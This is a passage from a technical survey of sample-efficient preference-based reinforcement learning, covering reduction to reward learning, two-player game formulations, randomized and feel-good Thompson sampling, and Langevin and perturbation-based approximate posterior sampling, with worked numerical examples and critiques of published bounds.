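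The number of episodes is the same as for the RL algorithm alone. The number of comparisons is of order d_R²κ²/g², up to logarithms, where d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the permitted error. This number depends on how hard the rewards are to learn, not on how long the RL algorithm runs, but it can still exceed the number of episodes. For example, a task might have 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and people comparing single steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for finding a policy within 0.1 of the best are then about 250,000 episodes and 26 million comparisons.

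The fixed reference adds to the number of comparisons P2R needs. A random policy usually produces a poor reference trajectory, so once the learner improves, nearly everybody prefers the new trajectory. To estimate a reward difference with a standard error of 0.1, P2R needs about 500 comparisons if the difference is 1 and about 2.2 million if it is 10. P2R cannot avoid this by comparing two nearly optimal trajectories, because it compares every trajectory with the reference.

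The method still needs some disagreement among users. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1, while a risky one earns either 3 or 0 with equal chance, so the risky policy is better on average. If the high outcome were 1.5, the safe policy would be better. Users who always pick the trajectory with the higher reward would make the same choices in both cases. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when users' choices contain no noise, or when the learner does not know the function that maps reward differences to preference probabilities.

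P2R runs fast when there are few enough states to list and people compare single steps. For a general reward class, its second step is as hard as computing the widths in PbOP, because it must find the two surviving reward functions that disagree most about a trajectory.

### Arbitrary preferences as a two-player game

When preferences form a cycle, P2R has no reward to estimate. Wang, Liu and Jin instead set up a game in which two players act in separate copies of the environment, so neither affects the other's states. A person compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory is preferred wins. An equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can gain by switching policies, is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

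If the verdict depends only on the two final states, the players can learn separately. Each runs an RL algorithm designed for rewards that change from episode to episode. At the end of each episode, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. In the cyclic population, one player may favour A until the other learns to play C, which makes B attractive, and so on. But if both players have low regret, their average play over all episodes is close to the balanced mixture that no opponent can beat.

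This is sparring for multi-step tasks, and it again requires online learning, because each player faces an opponent that keeps changing, whereas an ordinary RL oracle receives one fixed reward function. Suitable algorithms exist when the states are few enough to list. For the task with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the bound is about 2.5 million comparisons for a tolerance of 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With linear structure, the algorithm that Wang, Liu and Jin use also runs in polynomial time, but the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ comparisons, or about 6 × 10²³ for ten features, five steps and the same tolerance. If preferences depend on whole trajectories, their method instead uses OMLE's optimistic search.

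### What each oracle leaves undone

An oracle's strength is only part of what a theorem demands, because algorithms with modest oracles often add other conditions:

| Method | Feedback | Oracle | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMaxDB | Comparisons | Online regression | Few actions |
| FALCON | Scores | Offline regression | Few actions, independent contexts |
| OE2D | Scores | Offline regression | Contexts that are independent or shift mildly, and an easily computed bound on coverage |
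| Saha and Schapire's algorithm | Comparisons | Offline regression | Special function classes |
| P2R | Comparisons based on a reward | RL solver that tolerates small errors | A known link curve and a test for disagreement within the confidence set |
| Two-player learning | Comparisons of final states | RL solvers for changing rewards | None on the form of the preferences |

Regression oracles and RL solvers also solve different problems, so neither can replace the other. If a prompt has 16 candidate answers, planning only requires picking the one with the highest estimated reward, and the hard part is learning the rewards. If a robot's reward is linear in a few known features, fitting the reward is easy, but finding a good policy may take days of computation.

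A learner with both oracles still has to decide which comparisons would be informative. P2R does this by measuring disagreement within the confidence set. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' randomized algorithm avoids that measurement by randomly perturbing the estimated reward before passing it to the RL oracle.

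## Replacing the maximum with a random draw

An optimistic learner searches the plausible reward functions for the one under which some policy achieves the highest value. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, skips that search. The learner draws one reward function at random, with more plausible functions more likely to be drawn, and acts as if it were true. This leaves an ordinary planning problem with one known reward function. We assume for now that the learner can make the draw exactly.

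Suppose response A has a known reward of 2, and response C has an estimated reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5. An optimistic learner that adds one standard deviation to each estimate rates C at 2.5 and shows it. A sampling learner shows C only when the reward it draws for C is above 2, which happens about 21% of the time. Sampling has a clearer advantage with the 30 yes-or-no decisions, where optimism requires a search over a billion policies. The sampling learner draws one weight for each decision and uses the weight's sign to choose yes or no.

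### Randomized preference optimization

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this idea for tasks with many steps and rewards that are linear in d known features. In every round, their algorithm, randomized preference optimization (RPO), does the following:

1. It fits weights θ̂ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood, which here is logistic regression.
2. It draws weights θ̃ from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹. V and β are the matrix and radius of the confidence ellipsoid, so the draw varies most in directions that the comparisons have not covered.
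3. It passes θ̃ to the RL oracle, which returns a policy within 1/√T of the best for those weights.
4. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and a person picks the better trajectory.

The two policies tend to improve together, which helps RPO avoid the lopsided comparisons that P2R gets from its fixed random reference. RPO also chooses the comparison policy before making the draw, so the policy does not depend on the draw, as the proof requires.

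### Optimistic often enough

A single draw can easily be too pessimistic, but the regret bound still holds because a fixed share of draws are at least as optimistic as an optimistic learner's choice.

Let Δ(θ) be the largest advantage over the previous policy π′ that any policy has under weights θ. Optimism requires the maximum of Δ over the whole ellipsoid, which is the NP-hard step. But Δ is convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions. Now change coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1 and the draw becomes a standard Gaussian vector z. Write g for Δ in these coordinates. A convex function on a ball reaches its maximum at some point u on the surface, and convexity gives

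g(z) ≥ g(u) + s·(uᵀz − 1) for some s ≥ 0.

The draw is therefore at least as optimistic as the best point in the ellipsoid whenever uᵀz is at least 1. Since uᵀz is a standard normal variable, this happens about 16% of the time for any number of features, and the learner never has to find u. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a looser bound, p = 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 0.086.

To see why this is enough, split the regret of the new policy π in one round into two parts, leaving out the oracle's small error:

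[Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃)] + (θ̃ − θ*)ᵀ(φ(π) − φ(π′)),

where θ* are the true weights. The second part is estimation error. It is at most of order √d·β times the norm of φ(π) − φ(π′) under V⁻¹, which measures how uncertain the comparison is.

The first part is zero or negative when the draw is optimistic, provided that θ* is in the ellipsoid. When the draw is pessimistic, the proof bounds this part by the average uncertainty that an optimistic draw would have produced, again times √d·β. At least a share p of all draws are optimistic, so that average is at most 1/p, or about 12, times the average over all draws. Large regret in a round therefore requires that the learner's typical comparisons are still informative. The norms add up to order √(dT) over T rounds, and β is of order √(κd), so with high probability

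regret ≤ Õ(√(κd³T)).

### What the wider draw costs

An optimistic learner using the same ellipsoid has a regret bound of √κ·d·√T. RPO's bound is larger by a factor of √d, so with ten features it may take ten times as many comparisons to guarantee the same average regret.

The extra factor arises because the draws spread well beyond the ellipsoid. A Gaussian vector in d dimensions has a typical length of √d, while the ball has radius 1. In the first round of the 30-decision problem, with λ = 1, the exact optimistic bonus against a coin-flipping policy is about 5.5β. A typical draw gives the best policy an apparent advantage of about 24β, so the learner explores much more than optimism requires.

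Narrowing the draw is not always safe. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016), which introduced the constant-probability argument, gives an example where a uniform draw from the ellipsoid itself is never optimistic. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) reports that other researchers have constructed linear problems where sampling without the extra width has regret proportional to T. It also shows that some classes of linear bandits do not need the extra √d, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that its assumptions do not carry over directly to their setting. The learner in *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) uses a narrower draw while the uncertainty matrix passes a test and returns to the full width when the test fails.

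The constants are a bigger obstacle than √d. With ten features, rewards between −5 and 5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound in RPO's proof exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 3 × 10^14 rounds. The regret also excludes any episodes the RL oracle runs to learn the environment.

A variant of RPO is not designed to limit regret during learning. It centres every draw on zero instead of θ̂, explores for T rounds, then averages its weight estimates and plans once for the average. The resulting policy is within order √(κd³/T) of the best, so reaching a tolerance of ε takes on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that P2R needs κ²d³/ε².

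### Batches and the Cartpole experiment

RPO needs a person's input in every round. A batched version collects many pairs of trajectories before it requests any labels. It closes a batch when the determinant of the information matrix, calculated as if every pair had a label, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. It then greedily picks the pair that raises the determinant most, repeating this until the chosen queries are as informative by this measure as labelling every pair once. Annotators can label the chosen pairs in parallel.

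With ten features of bounded size and C = 1, a million rounds take at most about 170 batches, and the regret bound grows only by a constant factor. In the worst case, the number of queries is still of order T. Every round also still needs its own draw and its own call to the RL oracle, so if the oracle is PPO, a million rounds require a million training runs.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested three versions on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. They used ten random seeds. Each run had 30 iterations, with 30 PPO steps and five comparisons per iteration, so it used at most 150 binary labels. The simulator's reward function generated the labels. All three versions performed about as well as PPO trained on about 4.9 million numerical values of the true reward. The version with batches and query selection performed best and needed the fewest labels.

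The method reduces the feedback needed, but PPO still needs many simulated steps to optimize each drawn reward. The experiment had no version without noise, so it does not show whether the random draws helped. The noise was also smaller than the theorem requires, since β rose to only 3.4, while the formula gives at least 4.7 at 95% confidence even in the most favourable case. The results therefore show that the method can work on a simple task, but they do not test the regret bound.

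### Planning with noise and deciding when to ask

Wu and Sun (2024) avoid using an RL oracle in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward weights and to the estimated future value at every step. The noisy reward function still gives each step its own reward, so the algorithm can use dynamic programming, which an exploration bonus would rule out.

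Noise can make values far too large for states and actions the learner has rarely tried. PR-LSVI replaces these values with the highest possible future reward, and blends the two in intermediate cases. It doesn't simply cap the values because that would introduce bias into the proof.

PR-LSVI was the first algorithm for preference feedback with both a polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T. Its main regret term is of order d³H^(5/2)√(κT) when κ is large. RPO's bound has d^(3/2) in place of d³, but the bounds are not directly comparable because PR-LSVI's regret includes the cost of learning the transitions. PR-LSVI's bound also has a term of order d^(17/2)H^(11/2)κ^(3/2) that does not grow with T. With ten features and five steps, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 4 × 10^14 rounds, ignoring constants.

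The query rule is more practical than AURORA's because AURORA has to search a version space to decide whether to ask, while this rule needs only a modest number of random draws. After running both policies, the learner draws random pairs of reward functions and averages how much the two functions in each pair disagree about the reward difference between the two trajectories. It asks a person only if this average exceeds a threshold ε.

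A threshold of T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and T^(2b) queries, ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a query in every round, while b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with only 1,000 queries. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on T.

### Sampling from general classes

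For nonlinear classes, Wu and Sun propose preference-based Thompson sampling (PbTS), which keeps separate posteriors over reward functions and transition models. In each round it draws a reward function and a transition model, plans for that pair, and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. Learning the rewards contributes regret of order κ·D·√(T·log N), where D is a version of the eluder dimension for reward differences and log N measures the size of the class.

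Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draw a value function instead of a reward function and a transition model. The greedy policy can then be computed from the drawn function without separate planning. But to convert the value function into the trajectory rewards that explain the observed preferences, their method subtracts the expected next value at every step. This requires the transition probabilities, which they assume are known. They suggest estimating these probabilities from counts, which suits problems with few states.

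Feng and Fu's regret bound is of order H√(d·T·β), where d is now the Bellman eluder dimension, a measure of how many times the value functions can make new kinds of errors about the next step. The factor β is proportional to κ² and to the log-size of an enlarged class, which must contain every function the posterior could produce. A linear class stays linear after this enlargement. For a finite class, the log-size can grow in proportion to T, and Feng and Fu acknowledge that the regret bound may then also grow in proportion to T.

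They also incorrectly state that κ is 2 for the sigmoid, where it is never below 4. Wu and Sun give the correct value, which is 2 + e^H + e^(−H) when trajectory rewards can differ by up to H. The error may come from Wu and Sun's value for the straight line (x + 1)/2, which is 2. It does not change the form of the theorem, which keeps κ as a symbol, but the regret bound is proportional to κ. For H = 10, the correct value makes the bound about 11,000 times larger than it would be with κ = 2.

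### Good on average, bad in the worst case

PbTS has a guarantee only for Bayesian regret, the average regret when the true reward function is drawn from a known prior that the learner also uses. Feng and Fu present one of their theorems as a high-probability bound, but its proof also assumes that the true reward function is drawn from the learner's prior.

Optimism is unnecessary if the true reward function is drawn from the prior. Given the data, the sampled function and the true one then have the same distribution, so their best values are equal on average and only prediction error remains to be bounded. For linear bandits with scores, this gives Bayesian regret of order d√T without widening the sampling distribution. But Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be low even when regret is very high for a true function with low prior probability.

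*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with score feedback. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and a million equally likely reward functions. All of them give A a reward of 0.5. The true function gives B a reward of 1, and every other function gives B at most 0.4. Until the learner draws the true function, it shows A, and A's scores don't help it identify the true function because all the functions agree on A. The chance of drawing the true function therefore stays at one in a million per round, and the expected regret over a million rounds is at least 184,000.

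The Bayesian regret over the same million rounds is at most about 1, because the unlucky function is the true one only one time in a million, and with any other true function the learner rarely makes a mistake. Using comparisons does not remove the problem, because two independent draws would usually both pick A, and comparing A with itself gives no information. A developer who serves one real population would want a guarantee for that population's preferences, and a Bayesian bound gives one only to the extent that the prior is realistic.

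### The feel-good term

Zhang's remedy is to give extra weight to functions that predict high rewards. Ordinary posterior sampling with squared error gives a function f a weight proportional to its prior probability times exp(−η·Σ(f(x, a) − r)²), where the sum runs over past rounds and r is the observed score. Feel-good Thompson sampling multiplies this weight by

exp(λ·Σ min(b, max over a of f(x, a))).

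Here b caps how much reward counts, and λ sets the strength of the preference. The squared error depends only on a function's values at responses the learner has shown, while the new factor also depends on its values at responses the learner has never tried.

In the example, the true function predicts a best reward of 1 and the others predict 0.5. With λ = 0.001 and b = 1, the true function's relative weight grows by about 0.05% per round. After about 27,600 rounds, it has as much weight as the other 999,999 functions combined. The learner therefore soon tries B, and B's scores then confirm the true function's prediction.

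For K actions and N functions, Zhang proves an expected regret of at most 4√((K+2)·T·ln N) for any true function in the class, which matches SquareCB's order. For linear rewards, the bound is of order d√T, without the extra √d. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe that factor as inherent to Thompson sampling approaches, but Zhang removes it with a different weighting, at least for bandits.

The proof splits the regret into the drawn function's error on the action it ranks highest and the amount by which its highest value falls below the true highest value. The new term controls this shortfall. Zhang bounds the error with the decoupling coefficient, which limits a function's error on the action it selects in terms of an independently drawn function's error on the same action. The past scores keep the second error small. The coefficient is at most K for K actions and at most d for linear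 rewards, so the bound does not need an eluder dimension.

Zhang's term is a sum over all past contexts. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) also describes a version that uses only the current context, and the two versions need different proofs.

### Two draws for every comparison

With comparisons, adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises the highest reward. In a class that allows such shifts, Zhang's term would therefore favour inflated functions for no reason. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace it with a margin. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, makes two independent draws per round, and each draw selects the response it rates highest. The weight for the first draw includes

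exp(μ·Σ max over a of (r(a) − r(a₂))),

where a₂ is the response that the second draw selected in the past round and μ plays the role of λ. The weight for the second draw uses a₁ in the same way. Since the draws are independent, the first draw's function is also independent of a₂, given the past, and the proof relies on this.

For linear rewards, the expected regret is of order d√T for fixed B, but the constant contains e^B, which is roughly √κ. With ten features, rewards between −5 and 5, and a uniform prior, the explicit bound drops below the largest possible regret after about 1.1 billion rounds. RPO's bound does so after about 3 × 10^14 rounds, although it holds with high probability and covers tasks with many steps. For K unrelated actions and a reward function with d parameters, the bound of Li and colleagues is of order K√(dT).

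It is less clear how much the feel-good term matters outside constructed examples. In 2021 Zhang found that it reduced regret in a simulation with 100 features, on a problem where ordinary sampling explores too little. In 2024 Li and colleagues simulated 2,500 rounds with 32 actions and up to 15 features. FGTS.CDB had much lower regret than three methods based on confidence bounds, but it also performed well without the term. Both simulations used approximate draws.

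### Where the difficulty goes

The methods differ in which true reward functions their guarantees cover and in how hard the draw is:

| Method | Class | Guarantee | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Linear rewards | Every true reward in the class | Gaussian, easy to make exactly |
| PR-LSVI | Linear rewards and transitions | Every true model in the class | Gaussian, easy to make exactly |
| PbTS | General reward and transition classes | Average over a known prior | No known efficient method in general |
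| Feng and Fu's algorithm | General value functions | Average over a known prior | No known efficient method in general |
| FGTS.CDB | Linear rewards, with an extension to general classes | Every true reward, in expectation | No known efficient exact method, even for linear rewards |

RPO and PR-LSVI sample from a Gaussian instead of the true posterior, which is not Gaussian when the feedback consists of comparisons. Their proofs require only a distribution that is wide enough in every direction of the ellipsoid, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues and Wu and Sun could choose one that takes about d³ operations to sample. A general reward class has no such ellipsoid to determine how wide the distribution must be.

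The feel-good term makes sampling harder even in the linear case. Without it, and with a Gaussian or uniform prior, the logarithm of the posterior density is concave and has a single peak, so standard samplers work well. The feel-good term adds a maximum of linear functions to this logarithm. That maximum is convex, so the density can have several peaks. Similar convexity makes the optimistic step hard.

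For a finite class, the learner can sample exactly from the posterior by storing a weight for each function, as exponential weights does. A neural network's class is far too large for this, and an efficient sampler that worked for every dataset could also be used to fit the network. If the learner repeated every comparison in the data enough times, the posterior would concentrate on the functions with the best fit, and a draw would return one of them. Finding the best fit is hard in the worst case, so a fast, general method for exact posterior sampling with neural networks is unlikely to exist.

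## Drawing the sample approximately: Langevin dynamics and perturbed training

Computing the gradient of a training loss is routine even for networks with billions of weights, and two main methods use gradients to draw approximate samples from the posterior. Langevin sampling adds fresh noise to every gradient step, while perturbed training adds noise once, to the data or the loss, and then trains as usual. Both can run on a neural network, but the strongest guarantees cover only posteriors with a single peak.

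### Gradient descent with added noise

For a reward function r with weights θ, the loss is the log-loss on all past comparisons plus a term for the prior density p₀:

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)) − log p₀(θ).

The sampler repeats the Langevin update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2η/b)·ξ.

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers that the sampler redraws at every step. The inverse temperature b sets the amount of noise. With small enough η and enough steps, the distribution of θ approaches a density proportional to exp(−b·L(θ)), which is the posterior when b = 1. A smaller b widens the distribution. For example, if the posterior is roughly Gaussian, b = 1/4 doubles the standard deviation.

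Suppose θ is a single number, the reward of A minus the reward of B, with a standard normal prior, and A has won 7 of 10 comparisons. The gradient is then 10σ(θ) − 7 + θ, which equals −2 at θ = 0. With η = 0.1, b = 1 and a random number of −0.5, one step from θ = 0 gives

0 + 0.1 × 2 + √0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.02.

Without the noise, θ would move to 0.2 and, after more steps, settle at 0.58, its most probable value. The noise keeps it moving around 0.58, and the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.55. The sampler stops after a set number of steps and uses the current θ as its draw.

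Near the peak the loss is almost quadratic, and each step shrinks the average distance from the peak by a third. After ten steps, less than 2% of the starting point's influence remains. The finite step size also makes the spread about 9% too wide. Cutting η to 0.01 reduces this error to below 1%, but the starting point's influence then takes about 120 steps to fall to the same level. Some samplers instead remove the error with a Metropolis test, which randomly rejects some moves.

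Successive values of θ have a correlation of about 0.67 in this example at η = 0.1. An algorithm such as FGTS.CDB, whose proof requires two independent draws per round, therefore has to run two separate chains.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) show in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* that, for linear rewards with scores, the update converges to the Gaussian that ordinary Thompson sampling uses. They prove regret of order d√(dT), which matches the best bound for standard linear Thompson sampling. Their sampler avoids the matrix factorization of about d³ operations that an exact Gaussian draw requires.

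### Mini-batches add noise of their own

Each step of the full update passes over all past comparisons. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics instead uses a random mini-batch and scales up its gradient to estimate the gradient over the whole dataset. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies from batch to batch, and this variation acts as extra noise on top of the noise the sampler adds deliberately.

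In the example, a mini-batch of one comparison gives a gradient variance of about 21 near the peak. At η = 0.1, the mini-batch adds 0.1² × 21 = 0.21 to the variance of each step, slightly more than the 0.2 from the deliberate noise. The final spread is 57% too wide, compared with 9% for the full gradient. At η = 0.01 it is 6% too wide, because the variance from the mini-batch is proportional to η² and so shrinks faster than the variance from the deliberate noise, which is proportional to η.

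Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, prove that mini-batches can suffice in a bandit where feedback is a score and each action has its own parameters. Their sampler starts from the previous round's draw and takes smaller steps as data accumulate. The number of steps per round and the mini-batch size then stay constant however long the learner runs, and regret grows only logarithmically with T. If the sampler started from the prior each round, the number of steps would have to grow logarithmically with the number of observations.

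### One peak, several peaks and barriers

The result of Mazumdar and colleagues requires the log-likelihood to be strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. A sampler then drifts towards the single peak from any starting point. The number of steps and the mini-batch size are both of order c², where c is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

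This ratio can be very large for comparisons. The ratio found earlier for reward differences up to 10 was 5,500, for which the same formula would give about 30 million steps per round. The theorem does not cover comparisons, and the ratio would be smaller for a learner that mostly compares responses of similar quality. But the saturation that makes comparisons uninformative can also slow down the sampler.

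Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, replace concavity with a weaker condition, the log-Sobolev inequality. A posterior ν satisfies it with constant α if every distribution ρ satisfies

KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ J/(2α),

where J is the average squared difference between the slopes of log ρ and log ν. A sampler whose distribution is still far from the posterior must then see a clear difference in slope, which pushes it closer. The condition allows several peaks, provided that no deep gap separates them. The cost of a draw grows in proportion to 1/α².

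Whether this helps with reward networks depends on the size of α. Jorge and colleagues prove that the posterior satisfies the inequality if the prior does and the likelihoods of any two models differ by a bounded factor. A Gaussian prior and a network with bounded rewards meet both conditions. However, changing the log-density by up to R can shrink α by a factor of e^(2R). If rewards can differ by 10, one comparison can change the log-likelihood by about 10, so after ten comparisons the guaranteed α may be e^200 times smaller. The √T regret bound requires α to grow in proportion to the amount of data. Jorge and colleagues prove this growth for log-concave posteriors and some mixtures of them, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

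The slowdown does occur for some posteriors. Suppose two sets of network weights explain the verdicts equally well, but every path between them passes through weights whose log-loss is higher by h. At b = 1, the expected time to cross grows roughly like e^h. More data makes crossing harder if h grows with the number of comparisons. At 0.1 per comparison, h is 20 after 200 comparisons, and a crossing takes on the order of 500 million steps. After 400 comparisons, h is 40, and a crossing takes more than 10^17 steps.

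Many peaks in a network's posterior are harmless duplicates, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the rewards. A barrier between two peaks matters when they rank untested responses differently. Samples from a sampler stuck at one peak then disagree far less than samples from the full posterior would, so the learner explores too little.

### From sampling error to regret

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the sampler's distribution is within distance e of the posterior in a round, the approximation adds at most e times the largest possible regret to that round's expected regret. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL error of ε adds regret of order √ε per episode, as Jorge and colleagues show.

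Suppose the regret in one round is at most 1. A constant KL error of 0.0002 allows a distance of 0.01, which could add 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds. If the error in round t is instead at most 0.02/t, the sampler adds at most 200 in total, which preserves the √T rate. Even when α grows in proportion to the data, the bound on the total number of gradient evaluations needed for this accuracy grows like T^2.5, or about 10^15 for a million one-step rounds, ignoring other factors.

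Mazumdar and colleagues give an example in which a constant sampling error makes regret grow in proportion to T. Two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0. The sampler is nearly exact, but with a small probability it draws a reward of 2 for the worse action, and the learner then usually picks that action. If this probability shrinks like 1/√t instead of staying constant, regret still grows at least like √T.

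*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that keeping a standard measure of approximation error at a small constant does not guarantee sublinear regret. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) cites this result to justify stronger assumptions. If the error measure heavily penalizes a sampler for drawing values that the true posterior makes very unlikely, the problem can be fixed by choosing actions uniformly at random in about log T of the T rounds (14 in a million). The random rounds concentrate the posterior, and the sampler's distribution must then concentrate too for the error to stay small.

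These failures depend on where the error falls. The sampler of Mazumdar and colleagues can be off by order 1/√n after n observations of an action, which is comparable to the width of the posterior. They measure the error by how far probability would have to move to correct it, so their bound rules out a sampler that regularly draws values far from the truth. Slightly too much spread is also less dangerous than too little, since guarantees such as RPO's depend on the draws being spread widely enough.

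### Perturb once, then refit

A developer with a good training routine may prefer to leave it unchanged and randomize its input. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this produces an exact posterior draw:

1. Add fresh noise to every observed score, with the same variance s² as the noise already in the scores.
2. Draw weights θ₀ from the prior, and penalize distance from θ₀ instead of distance from the prior mean.
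3. Minimize the resulting squared loss.

With prior covariance I/λ, the minimizer is Gaussian and its mean is the posterior mean. The fresh noise gives the right-hand side of the regression equations covariance W = λI + Σxxᵀ/s². Solving these equations multiplies that covariance by W⁻¹ on both sides, so the minimizer has covariance W⁻¹WW⁻¹ = W⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. Each draw therefore requires one call to a least-squares solver.

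Comparison labels are 0 or 1, so a label of 1.3 is impossible under the Bradley–Terry model. The training loss is still defined for such a label, because the label appears only in a term that is linear in θ. *Exploration via linearly perturbed loss minimisation* (Janz, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a random linear term directly to the loss. Its method, EVILL, fits the model without noise, chooses the noise to match the curvature of the loss at that fit, and then refits with the noise included.

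In the example with 7 wins out of 10, the random term is W·θ, where W has a standard deviation of 1.82. The refit gives θ = 0.05 when W is one standard deviation above zero and θ = 1.18 when it is one below. The corresponding values from the posterior's Gaussian approximation are 0.03 and 1.13. The match is good because the loss is nearly quadratic over this range, but the match worsens when there are few comparisons or nearly all the verdicts agree.

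The right amount of label noise depends on the difference in reward. Its standard deviation should be 0.5 for an evenly matched pair, but only 0.08 for a pair whose rewards differ by 5. Earlier methods added equal noise to every observation. If the standard deviation is 0.5 throughout, the same approximation makes the estimate of a reward difference of 5 spread about six times too widely. Janz and colleagues found that matching the noise to the data substantially improved performance. They also give an example outside the logistic family, with rewards that follow a Rayleigh distribution, where EVILL still works but noisy labels lead to a wrong estimate however much data arrives, and regret grows in proportion to T.

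For generalized linear models, which include the logistic model, Janz and colleagues prove regret guarantees similar to those for Thompson sampling. They later found that the final steps of their proof contained an error inherited from an earlier paper. A 2026 correction recovers the regret bound, but the constants in the original appendix are unreliable. The theorem assumes that the training routine finds the exact minimum, which is realistic for logistic regression but doubtful for a neural network.

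Reweighting avoids calculating the noise. The developer multiplies each comparison's loss by a random positive weight with mean 1 and variance 1, then refits. In the example, the data's contribution to the variance of W is about 2.1 under reweighting and 2.3 under EVILL. However, reweighting cannot create disagreement that the data do not contain. If A had won three comparisons out of three, every reweighted fit would rate A higher, while the posterior under the same prior would give B a 12% chance of being better.

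Perturbing past data also does not help the learner described earlier, which keeps showing A because a million reward functions agree about it. Zhang notes that noise in A's scores affects all these functions equally, so it does not lead the learner to try B.

### Samplers compared on scores

The broadest recent comparison of these samplers comes from Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*. They tested several of them with and without the feel-good term. The feedback consisted of scores. In one test the rewards were linear in 20 features, and each method ran for 10,000 rounds with ten random seeds. Langevin sampling had the following regret at different strengths λ of the feel-good term:

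| λ | Average regret | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 236 | 186 |
| 1.0 | 613 | 340 |

In Zhang's two-response example, a suitable λ is about 1/√T, which is 0.01 here. At that value the feel-good term made no difference. A value ten times larger may have helped slightly, and still larger ones were harmful. Anand and Liaw report in their abstract that the term generally helps in linear and logistic problems, but their main results, all with λ = 0.5, support this only weakly. In the logistic problem, the term lowered the regret of Langevin sampling from 203 to 185, which is well within the variation between seeds. With a Metropolis test, it raised regret from 194 to 213.

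The width of the draw can matter more than its accuracy. In the linear test, exact Thompson sampling had a regret of 115, while Langevin sampling had 63. Langevin draws cannot be more accurate than exact ones, so the gap is most likely due to a difference in width. When Anand and Liaw set b to 1 instead of starting it at 1,000, the regret of Langevin sampling rose to 94.

Mini-batches were much less reliable. A variant that corrects mini-batch gradients with an occasional full gradient had a regret of 73 with 20 features but 19,237 with 40. With 40 features, the full-gradient sampler had a regret of 129. Anand and Liaw attribute the failure to outdated full gradients, which cause an error that grows with the number of features.

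For neural networks, they turned six classification datasets into bandit problems and ran each method with five seeds. The last column shows a much simpler method that usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally picks one at random:

| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with feel-good term | Occasional random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 |
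| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 |

The feel-good term lowered average regret by 1% or less on two datasets and raised it by up to 69% on the other four. Anand and Liaw suggest that noisy training already supplies enough exploration and that the extra optimism amplifies the network's errors. Random actions beat Langevin sampling on three of the six datasets, so these results give little reason to prefer Langevin sampling for networks in general.

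Jorge and colleagues got a better result with a neural network model of a simulated robot arm, although they could not confirm that the log-Sobolev condition held. Over 50 runs, their learner, which also received numerical rewards, improved faster than two standard RL algorithms.

### Tests with preferences

Li and colleagues used the stochastic-gradient Langevin update with the Bradley–Terry loss in their simulations of FGTS.CDB. They started with a step size of 0.005 and cut it by 1% after every round. By round 1,000 it was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so unless the sampler took a very large number of steps per round, its later draws hardly moved. They report low regret, so the procedure worked on these linear problems, but much of the later behaviour may reflect a sampler that had almost stopped exploring.

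With language models, an ensemble is a more practical approximation because one network can carry many small reward heads. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 such heads to a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma. Each head combines the shared reward estimate with a trainable network and a fixed random one. The fixed network acts as a draw from the prior, so the heads can disagree even about responses unlike any in the data, which reweighting alone cannot achieve. The added parameters make up less than 5% of the model.

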